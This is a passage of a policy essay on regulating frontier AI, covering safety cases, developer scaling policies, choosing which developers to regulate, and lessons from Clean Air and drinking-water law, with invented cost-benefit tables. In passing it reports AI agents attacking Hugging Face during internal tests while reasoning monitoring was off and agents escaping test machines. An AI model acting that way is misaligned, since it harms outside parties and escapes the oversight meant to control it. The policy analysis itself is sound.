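The law therefore needs to penalise developers both for failing to search and for ignoring what they find. In this example, a developer that cared only about money would search if the expected penalty for not searching was above $25 million, and would accept the delay if the expected penalty for ignoring the result was above $200 million. If the regulator caught one violation in four, the fines would have to exceed $100 million for not searching and $800 million for ignoring the result. A developer's wish to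 avoid a disaster would reduce these figures, perhaps by a lot.

Even then, a developer could comply by doing a cursory search that was unlikely to find anything. Coglianese and Lazer note a similar temptation in food safety, where a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would otherwise miss and that would be expensive to fix. Regulators want to use the firm's special knowledge, but that knowledge also helps the firm hide hazards.

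### Safety cases

One response is to make the firm defend its plan by requiring a safety case. For an AI model, the work might go like this:

1. The developer makes a precise claim, such as "Offering this model on our website will not materially increase a beginner's chance of making a dangerous pathogen."
2. It sets out an argument that divides the claim into smaller ones. It might argue that the model gives beginners little practical help, and that its safeguards would block most of that help anyway.
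3. It supplies evidence for each smaller claim, such as a laboratory trial with beginners and the results of expert attempts to get past the safeguards.
4. Someone else challenges the case by looking for mistakes in the evidence and gaps in the argument.

The last step matters because a case can seem convincing until someone asks the right question. Suppose the developer cited the 2025 laboratory trial in which beginners with AI did no better than those without it. A challenger would point out that the trial was too small to rule out that AI had doubled the success rate. The developer would then have to find better evidence, make a weaker claim or rely more on its safeguards.

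The best-known use of safety cases is in the North Sea. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators prepare safety cases. Since 1992 British regulations have barred operators from running an installation until the safety regulator has accepted their safety case for it.

North Sea regulators used safety cases alongside detailed rules. According to Coglianese's slides, the National Academies committee found that these regulators used every type of rule, including technical instructions, and had about as many rules as their US counterparts. So the North Sea's experience does not show what safety cases achieve by themselves.

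Britain also has the best-known example of a bad safety case. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The danger was missing from its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on finding dangers.

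An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Its staff will usually believe the model is safe enough to release, and they will write the case shortly before a planned launch. A regulator could pay independent experts to look for flaws in the case and require the developer to publish, or at least record, every objection it had not answered.

Researchers have begun adapting safety cases to AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or that a credible AI adviser considers it safe. The first is the simplest, but developers lose the ability to make it as models become more capable. After OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity,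 it could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous cyber abilities and had to rely on safeguards.

In September 2026 OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases for frontier training. A case made before training is harder to support than one made before release, because the developer cannot test the model yet and has to argue from forecasts of its capabilities and from the strength of its containment. But a case made only before release would come too late for some risks. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the model mainly responsible was still for internal use.

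### When a firm changes its own limits

A plan also protects people only while the firm keeps to it. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

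The change has some merit. Regulators want firms to revise their plans as they learn, and an honest policy may be better than a promise the company would break under pressure. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers might overtake it. But the change also weakened the limit in the situation where following it would have hurt the company most, and outsiders had no legal way to object.

A law that only required developers to follow their own frameworks would not have prevented this, because Anthropic could have complied by changing its framework first. Such a law would usefully stop developers from quietly ignoring their policies, but it would still let them adopt weaker ones.

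Lawmakers could also require developers to give notice of any change that loosens a limit, explain it, and wait for the regulator's approval. They could bar developers from changing the limit for a model they have already begun testing, so that developers can't adjust the limit to fit the results.

A duty on every developer would also make it easier for a company to keep a promise to pause. Pausing hurts a company mainly because its rivals carry on, so it would lose less ground if the law made them pause under the same conditions. This works only for companies that the law can reach, so a US rule would not remove the worry about foreign competitors.

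### Whether a regulator can recognise a good plan

One objection is that requiring a risk-management process only moves the measurement problem from the model to the plan. If an agency cannot tell how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, it may not be able to tell whether a plan makes one unlikely enough. Coglianese and Lazer accept much of this, writing that the conditions that make the other kinds of standard hard to use may also make it harder for the government to decide what counts as good management.

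USDA had this trouble even with continuous inspection at every meat and poultry plant. Its inspectors generally had the training to check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Staff in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

A regulator can often recognise a bad plan without knowing the size of the risk, even though, as the objection says, it could not certify that a plan keeps the risk below one in 100,000. USDA's reviewers could see that a plant's hazard analysis was incomplete without estimating how many people the plant would make ill. An AI regulator could reject a plan that did not address the theft of model weights, or that relied on tests that were probably in the model's training data. It could also compare developers' plans and ask why one company had left out a danger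 that all the others had included.

An AI regulator would also have far fewer plans to read. The federal rules on chemical accidents cover tens of thousands of facilities, so approving every plan in advance is impractical. With five to ten developers, an AI regulator could review every plan before a major release and review it again when the developer found something unexpected. It would need a small number of excellent experts, but they might be harder to hire than a large number of ordinary inspectors.

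The regulator would still have to check that developers did what they had promised. Coglianese and Lazer observe that an inspector can verify expensive equipment with an occasional visit, but may need to be present almost continuously to verify a routine practice. Many AI precautions are routine practices, such as monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of this kind during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an inspector who came once a year could easily have missed that.

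Private auditors could help, but an auditor has a reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays it. The regulator may therefore have to check the auditor's work as well as the developer's. It could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditors itself and billing developers.

A management rule therefore lets the regulator assess how the developer manages risk, which is easier than determining whether the model is safe but only partly answers that question. The regulator can find hazards the developer left out, weak arguments and broken promises. If it finds none of these, the developer has probably been careful, but the model may still pose a danger that nobody has thought of.

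### How much detail to require

A regulator can make plans easier to judge by specifying in more detail what they must contain. Massachusetts asks firms only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists the operating procedures a plant must write, including those for start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspection, and requires refresher training at least every three years.

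Inspectors can enforce the longer list more consistently, but each added requirement removes some of the freedom that justified a management rule. The Food and Drug Administration compromised on seafood by keeping its binding rule general and publishing detailed guidance, which processors could ignore if they showed that another method was equally safe. Firms may feel they have to follow such guidance anyway, because departing from it invites questions.

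*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) considers the same choice for frontier AI. A principle might require developers to make their systems safe and secure, while a rule might require them to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Rules make it clearer what the law requires and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

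The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and quickly building the regulator's expertise. Rules should then become more specific over time. This order assumes that people still understand the risks poorly, that safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. All three assumptions were reasonable in 2024, and the first two still look right.

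Close supervision is the most important part of the recommendation. Coglianese and Crum point out that a binding principle too vague to measure works much like liability, which takes effect too late to prevent a catastrophe. If officials discuss each developer's interpretation before release, the principle can affect decisions in time. But the regulator needs the most expertise at the beginning, when it has the least.

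### Regulating the developer

A plan usually covers a company's operations, so a law that requires one has to specify which companies must comply. Many proposals start by defining which models are covered. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A later version covered only those whose computing also cost more than $100 million.

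Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers should decide what to regulate based on the developer instead of a model's training computation. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released models that improved by spending more time on each question. The small version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but had almost certainly used too little training computation for the bill to cover it. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but that would cover more companies nowhere near the frontier.

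Covering models according to their dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, much like the firm that would rather not do the planning exercise. Developers could not escape a spending threshold by skipping a test. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

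Some dangers also do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from spies, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are dangerous only together. A plan for the whole company can cover all of these. Regular reports from the company would also avoid arguments over whether an updated model counts as a new one.

The spending threshold also has gaps. A large company might divide its research among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat connected companies as one. With so few frontier developers, an attempt would also be easy to spot. A small company that spends $200 million to copy a capability that cost the leaders billions is harder to deal with. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they don't have a very good answer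 for developers behind the frontier.

An agency that has decided which developers to regulate must still decide what to require of them. It could, for example, select developers by how much they spend and still limit each model's score on a particular test. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure, through risk plans, chief risk officers and independent auditors, to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

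## Whether departing from the preference is justified

An agency that told AI developers how to manage risk, or which safeguards to use, would need a reason for not setting an outcome instead. Executive Order 12866 calls for performance objectives "to the extent feasible" but has no test of feasibility. Congress has written such tests into several older laws on air pollution, drinking water and workplace safety. Those laws don't govern AI, but an agency could use their tests as a guide to when departing from performance objectives is defensible.

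### When EPA may regulate means

Under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, EPA normally limits what a new factory or power plant may emit and cannot require any particular technology. Section 111(h), in the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, lets EPA require a design, a piece of equipment or a way of working instead if it judges that it is not feasible to prescribe or enforce a limit.

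Congress defined "not feasible" narrowly. EPA must determine either that the plant physically or legally cannot send the pollutant through a stack or similar outlet, or that measuring emissions from that class of plants is "not practicable due to technological or economic limitations". The expense of meeting a limit is not enough alone.

Congress also attached conditions:

- The required means must reflect the best system that EPA finds has been adequately demonstrated, taking cost into account.
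- If EPA requires a design or equipment, it must also make sure that plants operate and maintain it properly.
- EPA must let a plant use an alternative if someone shows that it would reduce emissions at least as much.
- EPA must switch to an emission limit whenever one becomes feasible.

Section 112(h) gives EPA almost the same power over hazardous pollutants such as asbestos, but the U.S. Code refers there to "technological *and* economic limitations", which could mean that EPA must show both.

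Congress first added these exceptions in 1977, when the government was already in court over asbestos. EPA had proposed to ban all visible asbestos emissions during demolition, but concluded that crews often could not do the work without producing some. It required them to follow procedures instead, such as wetting asbestos insulation before knocking down the structure that held it. Federal prosecutors charged a company with failing to follow the procedures while demolishing a building in Detroit.

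The company had committed the crime only if the procedures were an "emission standard". In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that the procedures were not. They held that an emission standard is a quantitative level that a company uses techniques to reach, and that EPA could not turn a technique into a standard by calling it one. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that EPA had set no number because nobody could measure asbestos emissions, so the majority's reading meant that Congress had ordered EPA to do the impossible.

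By then Congress had given EPA the power it had lacked, and EPA reinstated the procedures. For AI, the case matters mostly to whoever drafts the statute. If Congress authorised only "performance standards" for frontier models, a court might rule that the agency had no power to require safety frameworks. But the majority relied partly on the severity of the criminal penalties, so a court might read a civil statute more broadly.

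EPA has to show that the exception applies before relying on it. In 2003 EPA required some ceramics kilns to burn clean fuels instead of limiting their emissions because, it said, it lacked the data to set a limit. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck this down because EPA had found only that it lacked measurements, not that taking them was technologically or economically impracticable. The court also observed that the rule would have no effect on emissions, since the kilns already burned clean fuels.

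An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Nobody has good data on how long most models' safeguards would withstand expert attack, but an agency could pay experts to find out. It could not practically measure the yearly probability of mass casualties directly, because by the 3/n bound, showing from experience alone that this probability is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 years without a disaster.

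### How EPA regulates germs it cannot count

The Safe Drinking Water Act has a similar exception. EPA normally sets a maximum level for each contaminant. The U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations* let EPA require a *treatment technique* instead if it finds that determining the contaminant's level is not economically or technologically feasible.

EPA has done this for viruses and *Giardia*, a parasite that causes intestinal illness. The eCFR's *Filtration and Disinfection* (1989) requires water systems that draw on rivers, lakes and similar sources to install and properly operate treatment that reliably removes or inactivates at least 99.9% of *Giardia* cysts and 99.99% of viruses.

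These percentages look like a performance standard, but operators do not have to count viruses at the tap. A system that does not filter its water must calculate every day whether its disinfection is strong enough, mainly from the disinfectant's concentration and contact time with the water. The disinfectant concentration in water entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. The operator must also control contamination in the area that supplies the water and have the system inspected every year. Systems that filter their water must keep its cloudiness below set levels.

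A water system can also use a filter type that EPA has not listed if it shows, through pilot studies or other means, that the filter and disinfection together consistently achieve the required percentages, according to the eCFR.

An AI agency could write a similar rule. It might require safeguards that stop 99.9% of dangerous requests in a standard set of attacks, and daily checks that the filters are running, staff are answering alerts and nobody has changed the settings. Developers could substitute another safeguard if it stopped the same share of those requests.

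However, a standard that requires a percentage reduction does not limit the harm that remains. If the untreated water contains 10,000 viruses, 99.99% removal leaves one, but if it contains a million, it leaves 100. Likewise, safeguards that stop 99.9% of dangerous requests let through ten out of 10,000 and 1,000 out of a million. EPA can partly control how many viruses are in the untreated water by requiring operators to protect the source, but an AI developer has much less control over how many people try to misuse its model.

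The percentages are also more trustworthy for water because scientists can test a disinfectant on the same kinds of organism that people might drink. Unlike those organisms, people attacking an AI system change tactics after its defenses are published, so an AI agency would have to update its standard attacks much more often than EPA updates its disinfection tables.

EPA has used the exception even for lead, which laboratories can measure in water at a reasonable cost. It required a treatment technique instead of a limit, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that choice. ELR's *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA* (1994), a summary of the decision, reports that a single national standard did not suit every water system, and that Congress had not clearly required a limit just because measurement was affordable. So a court may accept a broader view of infeasibility than the one in *Sierra Club*, depending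 on how Congress worded the statute and how the agency explains its choice.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act is looser still. It requires the Labor Department to express its standards for toxic materials in terms of objective criteria and the desired performance "whenever practicable", but doesn't define practicable. The department has also combined performance standards with prescribed methods. Its rule for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, limited workers' exposure to 0.15 milligrams of emissions per cubic metre of air and required particular engineering controls and work practices.

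### What an AI agency could borrow

These laws cover factories, water systems and employers. The Labor Department might use the workplace law to protect an AI company's staff from a hazard at work, but it could not use it to protect the public from the company's model. An AI agency would need its own statute, or would have to explain its choice under Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4.

An AI statute could borrow the Clean Air Act's test, which asks whether measurement is practicable. To use that exception, EPA must show that it cannot practicably measure emissions, not just that it cannot count the deaths from a particular plant's pollution. On that reading, an agency that can measure a model's score on a test of dangerous biology could not call a performance standard infeasible just because nobody can observe a catastrophe in advance.

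The agency's best reply is that EPA can infer much more about harm from emissions than an AI regulator can from a score. That is a reasonable basis for doing more than limiting the score. But it requires a different finding from the one in the Clean Air Act. The agency would have to show, separately for each danger, that none of the quantities it can measure tracks the harm closely enough.

The allowance for equivalent alternatives is also worth copying, because it restores some of the flexibility that a design standard removes. But a developer could not prove that its own safeguard reduced the probability of a catastrophe as much as the required one, so the agency would have to accept evidence that the two were equivalent on a proxy measure.

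Suppose the agency requires a certain filter, and both that filter and a developer's alternative stop 97% of attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the alternative is no more than one percentage point worse, testers would need about 1,600 independent attacks on each. A large developer could run that many. The result would cover only the kinds of attack the testers tried, so the agency would also need to look for ways the two safeguards might fail differently.

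### Testing OMB's reason with numbers

In the example of the two plants, flexibility only had to save more than the extra monitoring cost, because both rules cut emissions equally. For frontier AI, an agency has to add a third term, the harm from products that pass and are unsafe. A performance standard is then the better choice if

S > (P − D) + H

where S is what developers save through flexibility, P and D are the costs of checking compliance with the performance standard and with the alternative, and H is the extra harm to expect under the performance standard each year. For a single type of disaster, H is the difference in its yearly probability under the two rules, multiplied by the loss it would cause.

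The table compares a limit on a model's test score with a rule requiring a risk-management process. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly cost | Score limit | Process rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' costs of complying | $60 million | $200 million |
| Cost of assuring compliance | $20 million | $30 million |
| **Total** | **$80 million** | **$230 million** |

The process rule costs $150 million a year more. If it would help to prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, it breaks even when

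$150 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.00015

The process rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of the disaster by at least 1.5 in 10,000 more than the score limit does.

That sounds like a small reduction, but whether it is realistic depends on how much risk would remain under the score limit.

| Yearly probability under the score limit | Share of that risk the process rule must remove to break even |
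|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | More than all of it |

Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 100 will consider the process rule clearly worth the money, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 will consider it a waste even if it works perfectly. They might agree about everything else, including how good the process rule is.

Nobody can settle their disagreement by observing outcomes, because a rule that only just broke even would prevent about one disaster every 6,700 years. Tests of the model would not settle it either, and expert estimates of the reduction would be at least as uncertain as the calculated risks they started from.

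OMB's 2003 circular recommends break-even analysis for important benefits that an agency cannot quantify, so an agency would be entitled to use it here. The method works best when the break-even figure is clearly above or below the plausible range of risk. In this example the figure falls within that range, at least for anyone who thinks the yearly risk could be anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

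The result also depends heavily on the size of the loss and on costs the agency might leave out. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the break-even reduction falls to 1.5 in a million, and almost any rule could seem worthwhile. If the process rule also delayed useful products and cost the public $2 billion a year in lost benefits, the break-even reduction for a $1 trillion disaster would rise to about 2 in 1,000. An agency should show how both kinds of change affect the result, and should include the cost of containing dangerous tests.

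An agency also cannot assume that developers will do what the rule requires. The Regulatory Review points out that compliance could differ greatly between kinds of rule, and that a rule may produce too little compliance or too much. Suppose a process rule would cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by a further 2 in 10,000 if every developer followed it sincerely, but half of that reduction is lost because developers write plans and ignore them. The remaining 1 in 10,000 is worth $100 million, so the rule no longer justifies its extra cost of $150 million.

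Measuring benefits in something observable, such as a model's score on a biology test, could avoid these problems. If the score limit costs $80 million a year and lowers a typical model's score from 60% to 20%, it costs $2 million per percentage point. But OMB prefers final outcomes, such as lives saved, and test scores are only a distant proxy for those.

This preference does not favour the process rule, because the number of developers with a complete safety framework is at least as far from a final outcome as a test score is, and arguably further. An agency that rejected the score limit because scores are only proxies would have to explain why it trusted audits and plans more.

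### The case for waiting

One position is that an agency should keep to outcome rules, use whatever limits are workable now, and wait for better measurement before requiring anything else. The best argument for this position is that the alternative may be no better than a flawed performance standard. There is no good evidence that management rules prevent rare disasters. A rule about safety frameworks could, like EPA's rule for ceramics kilns, require companies only to continue what they already do and reduce no risk.

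Waiting can also be worth money if it leads to better information. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the process rule is equally likely to cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster by 4 in 10,000 or to do nothing. On average, it would prevent $200 million of harm a year at an extra cost of $150 million, for a net gain of $50 million a year. If a one-year, $20 million study could show whether the rule works, the agency could then adopt it only if it did, raising the average gain to $125 million a year. Waiting would forgo $50 million and the study would cost $20 million, but the extra $75 million a year would recover that total in about a year.

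This argument has two problems. First, an agency could adopt the rule immediately, do the study at the same time, and repeal the rule if it failed. That would be better than waiting unless repeal was difficult or the rule interfered with the research. Second, if the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, it may be that no study could ever show whether it works, in which case waiting would only postpone the same decision.

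Rules are hard to repeal, which is the strongest reply in favor of waiting. Companies invest in compliance, consultants sell services based on the rule, and established developers may come to like a requirement that newcomers find hard to meet. But a bad rule can be repealed even after ten years, whereas the harm from a pandemic cannot be undone. The argument for waiting is therefore strong for costly requirements with uncertain benefits, but weak for cheap precautions against irreversible harm.

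### The case for requiring a process now

The opposite position is that the agency should require a risk-management process immediately, because catastrophic harm is the last thing it should leave unregulated for lack of a numerical standard. Stevens made a similar argument about asbestos. Congress had attached the most severe penalties to hazardous pollutants because they were so dangerous, and he thought that was a reason not to read the law in a way that left EPA unable to control them.

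A process can also address dangers that nobody has yet built a test for. A limit on biology scores does not restrict a model that attacks computer networks, but a developer required to search for hazards might find that danger.

The comparison with asbestos is less favourable on one point. Nobody could measure how much asbestos a demolition released, but everyone could see why wetting it would help, because wet dust blows away less easily. It is much less obvious that writing a safety framework makes a catastrophe less likely.

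Some AI precautions resemble wetting asbestos. Encrypting a model's weights and restricting who can copy them makes the weights harder to steal. Cutting a test machine off from the internet makes it harder for an agent on that machine to attack outsiders. An agency can defend such measures by explaining how they work, even without an estimate of how much they reduce the risk. It would have more trouble defending a requirement to hold a quarterly risk committee meeting.

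The case for acting now is therefore much stronger for some means of regulation than for others. It is weakest when an agency uses the difficulty of measuring catastrophes to justify a long list of paperwork requirements.

### The case for combining them

A third position is to set performance standards for the risks regulators can measure and impose process duties for the rest. An agency might cap the rate at which agents take unsanctioned action against outsiders and set a minimum resistance to expert attack. It would also require a safety case covering risks that neither test measures, and prescribe a few basic protections against the theft of model weights.

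Drinking water regulation shows that combining different kinds of requirements can work. The EPA sets the percentage of germs that must be removed, limits related quantities that operators can measure, and requires inspections and backup equipment. If one safeguard fails, another may still protect people. The percentage also gives operators and inspectors a shared goal for the equipment, which an instruction simply to install a filter would not.

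The combination's weakness is that its parts may duplicate each other. The next table extends the earlier example, still with invented figures and a $1 trillion disaster. The combined rule costs less than the other two together because developers can use the same tests for both purposes.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Cut in yearly probability, compared with no rule | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
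| Score limit | $80 million | 2 in 10,000 | $200 million | $120 million |
| Process rule | $230 million | 4 in 10,000 | $400 million | $170 million |
| Both | $270 million | 4.5 in 10,000 | $450 million | $180 million |

Adding the score limit to the process rule costs $40 million and prevents another $50 million of expected harm, so it is barely worthwhile. If the process would already have found most of the models that fail the test, the combined reduction might be 4.3 in 10,000. The limit would then add only $30 million in benefits, less than its cost.

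The combination is still the easiest of the three positions to defend under Circular A-4, because the agency departs from OMB's preference only where it has to. It also makes the agency less dependent on any one kind of evidence. Developers still have to look for hazards if a benchmark turns out not to work, and a test may catch a danger that a careless search missed. But this holds only if the agency considers each part on its own merits, because wanting both is a poor reason to add an uninformative test or a plan that nobody reads.

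### When the required means go out of date

A rule that prescribes means can become harmful within a few years, even if it was sensible when the agency wrote it. Suppose an agency required every developer to screen prompts with a particular kind of filter. If attackers learned to get past it, developers would have to keep paying for the filter as well as for a safeguard that worked. A developer with a limited safety budget might pay only for the required filter.

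EPA's normal timetables would be too slow to prevent this. It must review its air standards for new plants at least every eight years and its drinking water standards at least every six. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within five months. An AI agency would probably need to review any named safeguard or test at least once a year, and also whenever developers or testers reported a serious new way around it.

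Frequent review may not be enough if the agency has no duty to act on what it finds. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to return to an emission limit once one becomes feasible, but the drinking water law's provision on treatment techniques has no such requirement. Nearly three decades after the D.C. Circuit upheld the treatment technique for lead, EPA still had not set a limit. Earthjustice (2022), representing environmental groups in a legal challenge, argued that EPA's original justifications no longer applied and that variation in lead levels did not rule out a limit. Whether or not that claim is right, a departure adopted because measurement is difficult can remain in place long after the difficulty is gone.

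Congress or the agency could make a required safeguard expire on a set date unless the agency finds again that a performance standard is infeasible. This would put pressure on the agency to keep up with the science, but a useful safeguard could lapse because the agency is short of staff or delayed by a lawsuit. For catastrophic harm, it might be better to keep the safeguard in force and require the agency to respond, within a fixed time, to any developer that proposes a measurable limit to replace it.

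Congress could also allow experiments. Section 111(j) of the Clean Air Act lets EPA waive its requirements for a plant that wants to try a pollution control nobody has adequately demonstrated. The control must be substantially likely to reduce emissions more than the standard requires, or at least as much at lower cost, and the plant must show that the control will not cause an unreasonable risk to the public. A waiver lasts at most seven years, or until four years after the plant starts operating, whichever comes first. EPA may grant only as many waivers as it needs to learn whether the technology works.

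A similar waiver might let one AI developer replace a required filter with a new method of monitoring, first for a few thousand users over a few months. The agency would learn whether the new method worked before other developers adopted it. Deciding what counts as an unreasonable risk would be the hard part, because even a small deployment could give an attacker the help they needed. The agency might therefore allow such experiments for cyber safeguards, where it can observe minor attacks, before allowing them for pathogen safeguards.

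### What the agency would have to put on record

A developer could challenge an AI rule in court, and OIRA would question the agency before that. An agency that wrote only that catastrophic outcomes are impossible to measure would be in a weak position, because its critics could point to everything about a model that people do measure. It would do better to publish the following:

1. **What it tried to measure.** The agency should list the methods it considered, what each would cost and how often each gives the wrong answer. *Sierra Club* shows the danger of confusing measurements that nobody has taken with measurements that nobody can take.
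2. **Why the available proxies are not enough.** For biology, it might cite the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners, while admitting that the trial was small.
3. **Why the required means should work.** The drinking water law asks EPA to examine a technology under field conditions and not solely in a laboratory. An AI agency could likewise ask for evidence from models that people are using.
4. **What the alternatives would cost and achieve.** These should include a score limit, a process rule and a combination. Even when EPA cannot set a limit for a contaminant, the drinking water law makes it publish the expected benefits and costs of both its chosen treatment and the other treatments it is considering.
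5. **How the rule can change.** The agency should say what a developer must show to use another safeguard, and what kind of measurement would lead it to adopt a performance standard.

The drinking water law is also a useful model for presenting uncertainty. When EPA publishes estimates of health effects, it must, as far as practicable, give a central estimate and any appropriate upper and lower bounds. It must also identify each significant uncertainty, the studies that would help resolve it, and the peer-reviewed research that supports or contradicts its estimates.

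An AI agency that followed this model would have to publish its numerical guesses about attackers and the spread of harm. A court could then see that the agency had reasoned from evidence, and researchers would know which uncertain number to study first. Publishing the guesses would also give opponents something to challenge, and some officials might prefer to describe the danger only in words, but their decision would still depend on the same guesses.

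The agency should also say which of its requirements depend on the break-even calculation. It could justify keeping test machines off the internet by explaining how agents have escaped from them, and that requirement would make sense over a wide range of estimates. The case for a $150 million process requirement depends much more on how likely the agency thinks a catastrophe is. If the agency put both requirements in one rule and defended them with a single estimate, a successful challenge to that estimate could endanger the cheap precaution as well as the expensive one.
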